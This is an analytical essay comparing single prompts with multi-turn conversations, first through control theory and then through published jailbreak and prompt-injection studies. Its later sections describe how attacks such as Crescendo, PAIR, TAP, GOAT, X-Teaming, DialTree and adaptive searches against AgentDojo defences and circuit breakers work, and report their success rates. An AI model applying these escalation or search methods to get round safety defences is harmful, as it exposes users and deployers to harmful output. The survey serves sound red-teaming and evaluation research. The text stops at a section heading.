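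The formal work on reachability mostly leaves this difficulty aside. Cheng and colleagues, for example, treat finding suitable messages as a separate problem of controller design. In the experiments in *What's the Magic Word?*, some of the tokens that a model had rated least likely to come next became the most likely after an optimisation program added four or fewer tokens to the input. A person would have had little chance of guessing those additions. Soatto and colleagues come closer to the practical question by considering how a user can reach less within a limited horizon, such as a prompt engineer's working day.

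The claim that an equally good prompt exists is also very weak, because once a conversation has produced the wanted text, a prompt can quote it and ask for a copy. The best final context in the proof may be of this kind, with a finished story in the model's last turn and a request to repeat it. For almost every successful conversation, some prompt would therefore have worked as well, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't yet have the text. A more useful comparison gives both controllers the same starting knowledge and lets them read the same number of model replies.

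Whether one prompt can replace a conversation depends on what the controller knows at the start as well as on the model. Suppose a user asks for a program that reads a table of sales records. The first version crashes at row 4,000, where the date format changes. The user pastes in the error message, and the second version works. A single prompt that mentioned both date formats might have been enough, and someone who knew the data well could have written it, but this user didn't know there were two formats until the program crashed.

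A prompt that mentioned both date formats would also differ from a full transcript because it would leave out the model's replies. *Found in Conversation* (2026) calls a single prompt information-equivalent to a conversation if it contains all the information in the user's messages. Such a prompt is easy to send from any chat window, but without those replies, the proof does not guarantee that it will match the conversation. It could also do better, for instance if the failed attempts in the conversation were misleading the model.

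A controller with a copy of the model's weights can also hold thousands of conversations in private and send only the most successful transcript to the public version. If the two versions behave alike and the public interface accepts a transcript that includes the model's turns, that single request is enough. The controller then needs no feedback from the public version, but has still read many replies from the private copy to find the transcript.

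Conversation can be a good way to search for a model's failures even if single prompts could cause all the same failures. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) compares automated methods for finding inputs that make a model fail in a specified way. The multi-turn search had a higher success rate than the single-turn search only for some tasks and models, but its later turns always uncovered additional failures. Single prompts that cause those failures may exist, and the single-turn search may have missed them.

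## What the controller gains by observing responses

A controller benefits from an observation, such as a crash that reveals a second date format, if it couldn't have predicted the result and would act differently because of it. In many systems, one of these conditions isn't met, so feedback adds nothing.

### When a fixed plan is as good

A system is deterministic if its current state and the controller's input completely determine its next state. Bertsekas (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, writes this as xₖ₊₁ = fₖ(xₖ, uₖ) and notes that the starting state and the sequence of inputs then determine every later state. A controller that has the functions fₖ and a feedback policy π can therefore compute its first input, π(x₀), use f₀ to get x₁, compute its second input, π(x₁), and continue until it has the full list of inputs. It can send this list without observing any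 states and get exactly the same result as if it had applied π to each observed state. In his *Lecture Slides* (2015), Bertsekas states the rule that open loop is as good as closed loop in deterministic problems.

A chat model with greedy decoding is close to this case if the controller knows the system prompt and can work out the list on a private copy of the model. Without that knowledge, a suitable list may exist, but the controller can't tell which one.

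When outcomes are random, observing responses can help even a controller that knows all the probabilities, because the best second input can depend on the result of the first. Bertsekas illustrates this with a two-game chess match. Timid play draws with probability p_d and otherwise loses. Bold play wins with probability p_w, which is below one half, and otherwise loses. If p_d = 0.9 and p_w = 0.45, and a tied match goes to one deciding game in which the player plays boldly, the best plan fixed in advance wins the match with probability 0.425. A player who starts boldly, then plays timidly if ahead and boldly if behind, wins with probability 0.537 and is therefore the favourite despite being the weaker player.

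### A hidden setting

Suppose a maths tutoring app follows one of m curricula, all equally likely. The system prompt names the curriculum, but the student can't see it. Each curriculum has its own name for the method the student wants explained. A request gets the explanation with probability 0.9 if it uses the matching name and 0.1 if it uses any other. Given the curriculum, the attempts are independent, as they would be in fresh conversations.

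With two curricula, one blind request succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the student first asks which curriculum the app follows and gets a correct answer, the next request succeeds with probability 0.9. If the student instead sends two requests, one with each curriculum's name, without reading the first response before sending the second, one of them must match. Both then fail with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.91, which is slightly better than asking first.

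With ten curricula, one blind request succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Two blind requests that name different curricula include the right one a fifth of the time, so the pair succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.91 + 0.8 × 0.19, or about 0.33. Asking the question first and then sending the matching request still succeeds with probability 0.9.

| Two messages, any success counts | 2 curricula | 10 curricula | 100 curricula |
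|---|---|---|---|
| Same name twice | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Two different names | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Question, then the matching name | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The row for repeating a name also shows that the usual formula can overestimate the value of resampling. With two curricula, a single request succeeds half the time, so the formula gives a success rate of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 for two tries. The true rate is 0.59, because a student who has picked the wrong name keeps it for both tries. The formula works for a given app, whose setting stays the same, but not for a success rate averaged over apps with different settings.

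The question is most useful when there are many possible curricula and the student has few tries. With ten curricula, the student would need nine different blind requests to do better than the question and one request. With a hundred, twenty would be enough, because even a wrong name works one time in ten. If wrong names never worked, the student would have to try all hundred to reach 0.9. If only the last response counts, extra blind requests don't help, and the success probability stays at 0.5 for two curricula and 0.18 for ten.

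The answer to the question may also be wrong. If it is correct with probability q and the student always trusts it, the next request succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.8q. With two curricula, asking first never beats making two blind requests, whatever the value of q. With ten, asking first is better even if the answer is right only 30% of the time.

Control engineers use "probing" to mean choosing inputs in order to learn about the system. In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) derive explicit terms for probing and for caution in the control of systems with unknown parameters, so that a controller can weigh the benefit of an experiment against its drawbacks. In the tutoring app, an experiment uses up one of the student's two messages. Reading responses can also take time or effort. Hansen, Barto and Zilberstein (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning for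 Mixed Open-loop and Closed-loop Control*, note that when sensing uses resources, it can be more efficient to carry out several actions in a row without observing the results in between. A user does this by sending three requests together and checking the results once.

The student in the example could instead list all the names in one message and let the tutor pick the one it recognises. Similarly, a system prompt could give the model instructions for each case, which would make the question unnecessary. When this works, as it often does in practice, feedback has no advantage. The example assumes that no such message exists, which is more plausible if there are too many cases to write out, if the user can't think of them all, or if the extra instructions make the model's responses worse.

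### Why a bare "no" may not help

Suppose the student doesn't ask about the curriculum but tries one name, reads the reply, and tries another if the first fails. This conversation is closed-loop, but with two curricula it succeeds with probability 0.91, the same as the blind pair. Switching after a failure is sensible, because the probability that the first name was right falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but the blind plan switches anyway.

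The same is true whenever any success counts and the controller learns only whether each response succeeded, as when a program sees only a judge's yes-or-no verdict on each reply. The controller has to choose another message only if every earlier one has failed, so its choices form a single list that a fixed script can also send. Reading the responses may let the controller stop early and send fewer messages, but it can't raise the probability of success.

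Feedback can do more only if different failures require different next messages. In the earlier story example, reading the draft helped because the two possible faults needed opposite corrections. An error message that identifies the faulty row is useful for the same reason.

### A limit measured in bits

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd proved a general limit on how much observation can add to control. They measured control by how much it reduces uncertainty about a system's state, and observation by how much information it gives the controller.

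Their basic model has one step. X is the state before the controller acts, C is the action it chooses, and X′ is the state afterwards. The entropy of X,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

is the uncertainty about the state in bits. It is 1 bit for two equally likely states, 2 bits for four, and zero if the state is certain. The entropy reduction is ΔH = H(X) − H(X′). An open-loop controller chooses C independently of X, while the choice of a closed-loop controller depends on X. The mutual information

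I(X; C) = H(X) − H(X | C)

measures how strong that dependence is. Here H(X | C) is the average uncertainty about the state that remains for someone who knows which action the controller chose. The bound is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C),

where ΔH_open is the largest entropy reduction that open-loop control can achieve.

Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, neither action reduces the uncertainty, so ΔH_open is zero. A controller that can see the state flips it only when it is 1. The final state is always 0, so one bit of information has removed one bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it supplies 0.53 bits of information, and the final state is 0 only 90% of the time. The uncertainty also falls by 0.53 bits, so the bound still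 holds with equality.

The proof in their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, treats a closed-loop controller as a collection of open-loop ones. Once the controller has settled on the action c, that action applies to all the states that could have led to it, and it can reduce their entropy by no more than ΔH_open. Averaging over the actions gives

H(X′ | C) ≥ H(X | C) − ΔH_open.

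Knowing the action C cannot, on average, increase uncertainty about the final state X′, so H(X′) is at least as large as H(X′ | C). Subtracting each from H(X) gives the bound.

The longer paper also defines ΔH_open more precisely, as the maximum over every possible distribution of starting states, not just the actual one. To see why this matters, suppose there are four equally likely states. One action sends states 1 and 2 to state 1 and leaves 3 and 4 where they are. The other sends 3 and 4 to state 1, 1 to 3, and 2 to 4. Either action, used without observing the state, removes 0.5 bits. A controller that can tell only whether the state is in the first or the second pair has 1 bit of information, and it can always end in state 1, which removes all 2 bits. It improves on the best blind action by 1.5 bits, more than the one bit it learned. The bound still holds because the first action removes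 a full bit when the state is known to be 1 or 2, which makes ΔH_open equal to 1.

To apply the bound to a dialogue, researchers would need the entropy of some state before and after a message, the mutual information between that state and the message, and the largest reduction in entropy that any blind message achieves from any mix of starting transcripts. Finding that largest reduction requires a search over all messages. An experiment could try only some of them, so it may underestimate the reduction and make the bound look tighter than it is. The state is also hard to choose. If it is the whole transcript, almost no state occurs twice in any feasible number of conversations, and a simple estimate would treat every variation in the controller's messages as information about the transcript.

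A coarser state is easier to measure. In the story example, it could record only whether the draft is on target, too formal or too casual. The first draft then has an entropy of 1.49 bits. The controller takes a different action in each of the three cases, so the mutual information between state and action is also 1.49 bits. If a failed correction leaves the draft unchanged, the final draft has an entropy of 0.48 bits, and the conversation has removed about 1 bit. The bound holds here but is uninformative, because there were only 1.49 bits of uncertainty to remove. It becomes informative only if the controller learns just a small part of the state and messages sent without reading the draft remove little uncertainty.

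Another risk is that the bound may fail if the state is too coarse. For example, if the draft contains a hint about the system prompt and the controller uses it, a state that records only formality omits that information. The state has to include everything that both influences the controller's choice and affects the next response.

Entropy is also a poor measure of whether the user got what they wanted. The outcome of a request has the same entropy, 0.47 bits, whether the request succeeds 90% of the time or fails 90% of the time. With ten curricula, asking the diagnostic question raises the student's chance of success on the next request from 0.18 to 0.9, but the entropy of that outcome falls only from 0.68 to 0.47 bits. Touchette and Lloyd describe limiting entropy as only a prerequisite for control. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne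 and Sandberg later extended the analysis to more general, convex cost functions. But a limit based on mutual information doesn't apply to every measure of success. In *Side-Information In Control and Estimation*, Ranade and Sahai measured the value of extra information by how much it changes a system's growth rate, and gave a counterexample in which mutual information does not seem to be a bound.

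Touchette and Lloyd give a multi-turn version in which every quantity is conditional on the controller's earlier actions, so only the information added by the latest observation counts at each turn. In a conversation, a fifth draft that repeats the fault of the fourth would add very little information.

### The adaptivity gap

Computer scientists who study decisions under uncertainty compare adaptive policies with plans fixed in advance by the expected value each achieves. Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, proposed the adaptivity gap as a measure. For a single problem, it is the expected value of the best adaptive policy divided by that of the best fixed plan. The gap for a class of problems is the largest such ratio, or the limit that the ratios approach. A gap of 1 would mean that observation never improves the best expected value.

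In their problem, a knapsack has a capacity of 1, and each item has a known value and a random size. The packer learns an item's size only by putting it in. The process ends when an item overflows the knapsack, and that item's value doesn't count. Scheduling jobs of uncertain length before a deadline has the same form.

One of their examples has three items, each worth 1. Item 1 has size 0.2 or 0.6 with equal probability, item 2 always has size 0.8, and item 3 has size 0.4 or 0.9 with equal probability. The best fixed order is 1, 2, 3. Item 2 fits only if item 1 is small, so the expected value is 1.5. An adaptive packer inserts item 1 and observes its size, then adds item 2 if item 1 is small or tries item 3 if it is large. This raises the expected value to 1.75, which is 7/6 of the value of the best fixed order.

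Dean and colleagues proved that the ratio never exceeds 4, whatever the values and size distributions, so planning the whole order in advance can always achieve at least a quarter of the best adaptive value. They also found instances with a ratio close to 1.25. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, raised this lower bound to about 1.37, so the largest possible ratio lies between about 1.37 and 4. In a riskier version, where an overflow forfeits everything in the knapsack, they showed that the largest possible ratio lies between 2 and 8.47.

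Barak and Talgam-Cohen also calculated the value of a single look at the contents. In the risky version, the best policy with one look achieves at most 1 + ln 2 (about 1.69) times as much as the best blind plan, and some instances attain that ratio. In other instances, full adaptivity is still at least 1.18 times as good as one look. They mention language-model prompting as a reason to study limited observation, since each follow-up costs money, takes time and often adds little benefit, but they did not measure this.

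The knapsack guarantees don't apply to conversations. Item sizes in the knapsack problem are independent, so observing one item's size shows how much space is left but gives no information about the other items. In the tutoring app, the student learns from a single answer which of all the possible requests will work. If wrong names never worked, two blind requests would succeed with probability 1.8/m for m curricula, compared with 0.9 for the question followed by the matching request. The ratio is m/2, which is 5 for ten curricula and 500 for a thousand, so it has no upper bound. With the original 10% success rate for wrong names, two blind requests succeed at least 19% of the time, and the ratio stays below 4.8 however many curricula there are. The gap in a conversation therefore depends heavily on how often an uninformed message succeeds by luck.

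*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) gives another guarantee, for greedy policies, which don't plan ahead. In one example, someone installs sensors one at a time, learns after each whether it works, and wants to cover as much area as possible. A greedy policy always picks the location with the highest expected gain given the results so far. It achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best adaptive policy achieves with the same number of sensors. This compares one closed-loop policy with another, so it doesn't bound the benefit of observing. The guarantee requires that an extra item, such as a sensor, never hurts and that returns diminish, meaning that an item's expected gain never rises as the controller observes more.

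Conversations can easily violate this condition. With ten curricula, a request that uses a particular name has an expected success of 0.18 before the diagnostic question and 0.9 after an answer that confirms the name. A greedy student would never ask the question, because the question itself has no chance of producing the explanation. The student would instead make two blind requests, with a success probability of 0.33. Golovin and Krause also show that, without diminishing returns, it can be extremely hard to find a policy anywhere near the best.

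Their guarantee does apply to the narrower task of identifying the hidden setting, since they prove that ruling out possibilities with tests has diminishing returns. If the tutor answered only yes-or-no questions, four would be enough to tell ten curricula apart, because four answers can distinguish up to sixteen cases. The student could choose all four questions in advance, send them in one message, and read the answers before making the request. That single observation would reveal as much about the curriculum as a longer exchange could.

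## Measured success of adaptive and gradual-escalation attacks

Someone trying to jailbreak a model doesn't know in advance which requests will work. Researchers have measured how much seeing the model's responses helps attackers, both those who use earlier responses to improve a single prompt and those who adjust their messages within a conversation.

### Searching for a single prompt

PAIR and TAP, both from 2023, are early programs for adaptive prompt search. In PAIR, one language model writes a prompt, reads the target model's response and rewrites the prompt. TAP follows several lines of revision at once and drops the unpromising ones.

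PAIR and TAP have had modest success on later models. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, ran them against 12 models with 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and used GPT-4o as the judge. On average, PAIR succeeded on 17.6% of requests and TAP on 22.4%. The paper counts this as one attempt per request, although each attack sent the target around 40 queries.

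A search with a larger budget and more information about the target can do far better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, for most of which the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of the 12 are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something, such as a calendar entry, that a model will read while working for someone else.

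Nasr and colleagues tested most of these defences in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent handles messages, travel and files. They chose 80 test cases and let a search program query the agent up to 800 times in each. Each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed eight new texts after reading some of the earlier ones, the agent's responses to them, and another model's scores from 1 to 10. They explain that a plain success-or-failure signal would have made the search almost random. This fits the earlier argument that a bare "no" gives a controller little information.

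The baseline for the search is AgentDojo's standard attack text, which never changes. The table gives success rates for five of the set-ups. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching alter the prompt so that the user's own request stands out. PIGuard is a separate model that screens incoming text. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different user request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions both times.

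| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard text | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, standard text | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Nasr and colleagues report a success rate above 90% against most defences, but their search never exceeded 81% on GPT-5 Mini. They expect that a larger budget would raise this rate. Successful attacks on undefended models took a median of 13 queries for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 for GPT-5 Mini.

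Both sides of this comparison use a single text, but they get different numbers of tries. A fixed text with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 45% chance of never succeeding if it gets one try in each of 80 cases, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once if it got 800 tries in a single case. The zeros for GPT-5 Mini therefore don't show that plain resampling would have failed, because the comparison never gives the standard text 800 tries.

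Giving the attacking model a description of the defence also helped. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacking model had no information about the defence and in 95% when it had a full description. The attacking model received the same kind of feedback in both conditions, so the description probably accounts for most of the difference.

Nasr and colleagues used another method against circuit breakers, a jailbreak defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal activity when it begins to produce harmful content. They trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful outputs. The attacker had 32 sessions of five tries for each request and received the method section of the circuit breakers paper. Its score depended partly on the target's token probabilities, which a chat user can't see. The attacker had a 100%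 success rate on HarmBench.

The researchers also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions before submitting another text. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this comparison treats all the participants as one attacker. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Counting by submission instead of by scenario gives a much lower success rate. In the MELON scenario, 1.1% of submissions against GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort succeeded.

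If an agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, an attacker's text can't influence which actions it takes, however many responses the attacker reads. Nasr and colleagues excluded such defences because the attack would be certain to fail in most of their scenarios. These defences suit only a limited range of tasks, since an agent often needs to read something before it can decide what to do.

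### Gradual escalation

Crescendo, the attack in Russinovich, Salem and Eldan's *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), starts with a harmless question and moves towards the prohibited content in small steps that build on the model's own responses. In the automated version, GPT-4 chooses each message using the target's latest response, summaries of earlier ones, and a judge's estimate of how much of the task the target has completed.

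A conversation lasts up to ten rounds. If the target refuses, the program deletes the refused message from the transcript and tries a different one, up to ten times. The program uses the refusal to choose its next message, but the refusal can't affect the target's later responses. This combines a closed-loop conversation with the fresh start that each attempt gets in adaptive prompt search. Chat users can do the same where the interface lets them edit an earlier message.

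Russinovich and colleagues compared Crescendo with four other attacks on 50 requests from AdvBench, an older collection. A GPT-4 judge decided whether each attack succeeded, a second GPT-4 judge checked the first one's reasoning, and the researchers reviewed the highest-scoring results by hand. In the table, the first figure for each model is the average success rate across runs, and the second is the share of requests on which at least one run succeeded.

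| Attack | Arrangement | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Closed-loop conversation | 56.2% / 98% | 82.6% / 100% |
| PAIR | Adaptive prompt search | 40.0% / 76% | 33.0% / 80% |
| Many-shot jailbreak | Single long prompt | 37.0% / 86% | 35.4% / 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | Questions written in advance | 35.6% / 82% | 42.4% / 92% |
| Chain of Attack | Closed-loop conversation | 22.0% / 22% | 24.0% / 24% |

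The paper's abstract reports Crescendo's advantage as 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro. Each percentage is the gap in success rates divided by Crescendo's success rate. In percentage points, the advantage is 16 to 34 on GPT-4 and 40 to 59 on Gemini Pro.

The comparison is fairer than many, because every attack that needed an attacking model used GPT-4, and all but Chain of Attack had ten runs. However, each Crescendo run has up to ten rounds to succeed, while the many-shot prompt gets one response. The many-shot attack may also have been weaker than the original, because its inventors had not released their examples and Russinovich and colleagues had to substitute others. Chain of Attack also adapts during the conversation but came last, so a closed loop is not sufficient for a high success rate.

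Some of Crescendo's successes needed only the opening message. In a separate test with 15 tasks and five models, the researchers recorded the fewest turns any successful run took. That number was one in 13 of the 75 task-model combinations.

The paper's most direct evidence on whether reading the target's responses helps comes from a replay test. Russinovich and colleagues took the messages from successful conversations with other models and sent them unchanged, as fixed scripts, to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. The scripts worked on most tasks, and on one task they succeeded at least 90% of the time against both models. But conversations adapted to the target did better, and on some tasks the scripts almost never worked. Some scripted messages referred to things that only the original model had said, which put the scripts at a disadvantage. However, the researchers had chosen only scripts that had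 already succeeded against another model, which favored them.

### Human red-teamers

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced red-teamers to chat with versions of Llama 3 8B with different defences. The red-teamers saw only the model's text. Each had up to 30 minutes per request, and if the first person failed or only partly succeeded, others could start again without knowing what had been tried. The researchers also ran six automated single-turn attacks, including PAIR, on the same 240 HarmBench requests.

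People succeeded on 51.7% of the requests against circuit breakers, while at least one of the six programs succeeded on 8.3%. The rates were 75.4% and 10.0% against a defence called LAT, and 87.9% and 68.3% against one called DERTA. Judging standards don't explain the gap, because they were stricter for human attacks. The red-teamer, a reviewer and GPT-4o all had to approve a human success, while only one person and GPT-4o had to approve a program's.

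The two sides differed in almost everything else. The programs had one turn and their default computing budgets, and two of them could use the model's weights. The people had as many turns as they liked, a choice of three temperatures, and long experience with other models. Red-teamers also reported going back to an earlier point in a conversation, or restarting it, after the model stopped cooperating. Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison.

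About 92% of the successful conversations took more than one turn. This does not show that one message would not have been enough, because nobody had asked the red-teamers to succeed in one message. Li and colleagues suggest a single-message test as future work, along with attempts to condense successful conversations into single prompts.

Other results for circuit breakers make it doubtful that the conversations elicited anything a single prompt couldn't. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tests automated Crescendo against a circuit-breaker model, with 20 attacks per request and up to ten turns each. It compares the result with an earlier finding for single-turn attacks that were not used to train the defence. The table also includes the rates from Li and colleagues and from Nasr and colleagues.

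| Attack on circuit breakers | Form of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar single-turn attacks, average | Single prompt | 3.8% |
| PAIR, as run by Li and colleagues | Single prompt | 5.4% |
| Any of six programs, Li and colleagues | Single prompt | 8.3% |
| Human red-teamers, Li and colleagues | Conversation | 51.7% |
| Automated Crescendo | Conversation | 54.2% |
| Trained attacker, Nasr and colleagues | Single prompt | 100% |

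The last row suggests that effective single prompts existed and that the weaker programs failed to find them. The other rows alone would suggest that conversations can get past this defence and single prompts mostly can't. The rates come from different test sets and judges, so small differences mean little. The trained attacker also had 160 tries per request and could use token probabilities, while the red-teamers had only the text on their screens. The results therefore don't show whether people with the same limited information could have found those prompts without a conversation.

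### Programs that hold the conversation

Human red-teaming is expensive, so several groups have built programs to do similar work. In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024) gave an attacking model descriptions of seven known techniques and told it to choose among them as the conversation developed. Before each message, the model writes observations about the target's last response and a plan for what to do next. Unlike the attacking model in automated Crescendo, it gets no scores from a judge during the conversation.

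GOAT used up to five turns in each of ten conversations per request. It succeeded on 97% of 100 requests against Llama 3.1 8B and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 3 70B judged every response, and a request counted as a success if any response in its ten conversations was judged unsafe, so the attacker had up to 50 chances per request.

Pavlova and colleagues also ran their own version of Crescendo with the same attacking model, number of attempts and limit of five requests per conversation as GOAT, a level of matching that is rare in this literature. GOAT did better on all five target models. But both methods are closed-loop conversations, so the result shows only that one way of using feedback worked better than another. The five-turn limit probably hurt Crescendo more, because its success rate took more turns to peak.

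In *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model writes several different plans for each request, and another holds a separate conversation with the target based on each plan. GPT-4o scores every response from 1 to 5, and if the score falls, another program rewrites the last message. The attack succeeds if any response scores 5. With the standard ten plans and seven turns per conversation, the target can produce 70 responses per request, not counting responses to rewritten messages.

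On HarmBench, X-Teaming succeeded on 94.3% of requests against GPT-4o. The paper lists 39.0% for PAIR, 46.0% for Crescendo and 70.5% for CodeAttack, the best single-turn method. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Crescendo beat CodeAttack, 50.0% to 39.5%. The number of turns and attempts differed across these methods. GPT-4o also guided X-Teaming and judged whether it had succeeded, which may have inflated X-Teaming's rate. HarmBench's own classifier agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts 84.5% of the time.

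Rahman and colleagues tested different attack budgets on a version of Llama 3 8B that had extra training to resist multi-turn attacks. With ten plans, each run as a separate conversation, and no rewriting, the success rate rose from 19.5% with two turns to 92.7% with eight, then fell to 87.8% with ten. At seven turns, it rose from 70.7% with ten plans to 97.6% with forty. Adding turns or plans also gives the attacker more chances to succeed. The widely quoted 96.2% success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the largest budget, 50 plans and ten turns, which allowed up to 500 responses per request before any rewriting.

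Guo and colleagues, who ran the tests of PAIR and TAP described earlier, instead trained an attacker that needs very few queries. Their method, DialTree, starts with Llama 3.1 8B and 397 example conversations. It then uses reinforcement learning in five-turn conversations with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. During training, the attacker tries several messages at each turn to compare the conversations that follow. In the tests, it held a single conversation of up to five turns with each target, without branching.

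DialTree succeeded on an average of 81.5% of requests across the 12 models, including 86% on GPT-4o and 71% on Claude Sonnet 4. It used at most five queries per request, compared with around 40 for TAP, so its advantage over the older single-prompt methods can't come from more queries at test time. But the controllers differed greatly in skill, because DialTree had learned from many earlier conversations, while PAIR and TAP rely on an attacking model with no such training. Jailbreak-R1, a single-prompt attacker that also learned by reinforcement learning, averaged 15.2% in the same tests. This comparison is closer, but the two attackers came from different groups with different training data.

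Guo and colleagues also trained versions of DialTree for conversations of different lengths. Success rose on all three target models as the length increased from one turn to five, and fell slightly at seven. The one-turn version is probably the best single-prompt baseline in these studies, because it came from the same group and had the same kind of training as the longer versions. However, a five-turn conversation has five opportunities to succeed instead of one.

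Having more attempts may not fully explain the success of multi-turn attacks. The target gave a fully harmful response in 26.1% of conversations at the first turn and in 60% at the fourth, after which the rate levelled off. These appear to be separate rates for each turn, so they should have stayed roughly flat if later messages were just further attempts. The rise could mean that the attacker was learning from the responses, or that the earlier turns had made the target more compliant whether or not the attacker read its responses. The opening message is also part of a longer plan, so 26.1% may understate what the same attacker could do with only one message.

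### Older attacks on newer models

Success rates for the same attack on the same model can differ greatly between papers. On GPT-4o, Rahman and colleagues list 39.0% for PAIR and 84.5% for ActorAttack, another multi-turn method, and report 94.3% for their own X-Teaming. For the same three attacks, Guo and colleagues measured 18%, 25.5% and 48%. Both papers used HarmBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge, but Guo and colleagues allowed one attempt and limited the number of queries. Updates to GPT-4o or differences in implementation may also have contributed. A drop from one paper to the next is therefore weak evidence that models have become safer.

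Comparisons within a paper are more informative than comparisons across papers. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the older attacks did much worse on some of the newer models, while DialTree still did well on most of them.

| Attack | GPT-4o (2024) | Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | Grok 4 (2025) | GPT-oss-20B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 18% | 2.5% | 8.5% | 3% |
| TAP | 20% | 4% | 22.5% | 3.5% |
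| X-Teaming | 48% | 9.5% | 10.5% | 29% |
| DialTree | 86% | 71% | 75% | 53.5% |

The results for GPT-5 Mini are similar. AgentDojo's standard text failed in every case, while the adaptive search succeeded in most. This may be because training against known attacks protects a model mainly from those attacks. Rahman and colleagues saw this when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on conversations generated with ActorAttack. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 44.0% to 8.9%, but X-Teaming's fell only from 80.5% to 49.1%, and X-Teaming reached 93.7% with its largest budget.

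All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often the same attacks would succeed against today's leading models. Even if an old attack rarely worked on a new model, an attacker who can adapt to that model might still succeed often.

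## Separating feedback from extra turns and extra attempts

An attacker in a closed-loop conversation can read each of the model's responses before writing the next message. Compared with someone who sends a single prompt, the attacker also gets more turns, more responses that might count as a success, and more text in the model's context. Any of these differences could raise the success rate, so measuring the effect of feedback requires holding the other three fixed.

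### What repeated attempts can explain

A prompt with a success probability p of 20% has a 67% chance of working at least once in five independent tries, by the resampling formula given earlier (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

Extra attempts alone can account for some large differences between conversations and single prompts. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 86% of the time over five turns and 35% of the time in one, and attributes the difference to the attacker's use of feedback. Five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time.

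However, that calculation assumes that every request is equally hard. Suppose instead that half the requests have a 60% chance of success per try and the other half have 10%. The average is still 35%, but five tries now succeed on 99% of the easier half and 41% of the harder half, or 70% overall. If 35% of requests always worked and the rest never did, extra tries would add nothing. The two averages are therefore consistent with extra attempts explaining all of the gain or none of it.

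Unequal difficulty also affects how success grows over many tries. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) measured an attack that sends many random variations of a request and counts the request as a success if any variation works. The success rates roughly followed −log(success rate) = aN⁻ᵇ, where N is the number of tries and a and b are fitted constants. Once most requests have succeeded, the share that has not falls roughly in proportion to N⁻ᵇ. This is much slower than if all requests were equally hard, in which case each further try would cut that share by the same factor.

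A mixture of easy and hard requests is enough to produce such a curve. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after N tries would be the integral of (1 − p)ᴺ, which is 1/(N + 1). Each halving of the failure rate would then take about twice as many tries. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the measured curve is a clean power law, but agrees that averaging over requests with different success rates gives curves of roughly this shape.

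A good resampling baseline therefore needs a separate estimate for each request. If k of M stored responses to a request are successes, the chance that n randomly chosen responses include at least one success is 1 − C(M − k, n)/C(M, n), where C(M, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from M. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses an exact count of this kind, and warns that it describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts differ. With greedy decoding, for example, repeating a prompt produces the same response. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of tries, and its main experiments had a median ratio of 0.97 to 1.00.

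Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 5% of harmless responses as successful attacks, and its errors are independent, ten harmless responses have about a 40% chance of including at least one false success. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *SEMA-Auto* to attacks that stop as soon as a built-in judge reports a success, because some conversations will end on the judge's error.

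### Fixing the budget and the judge

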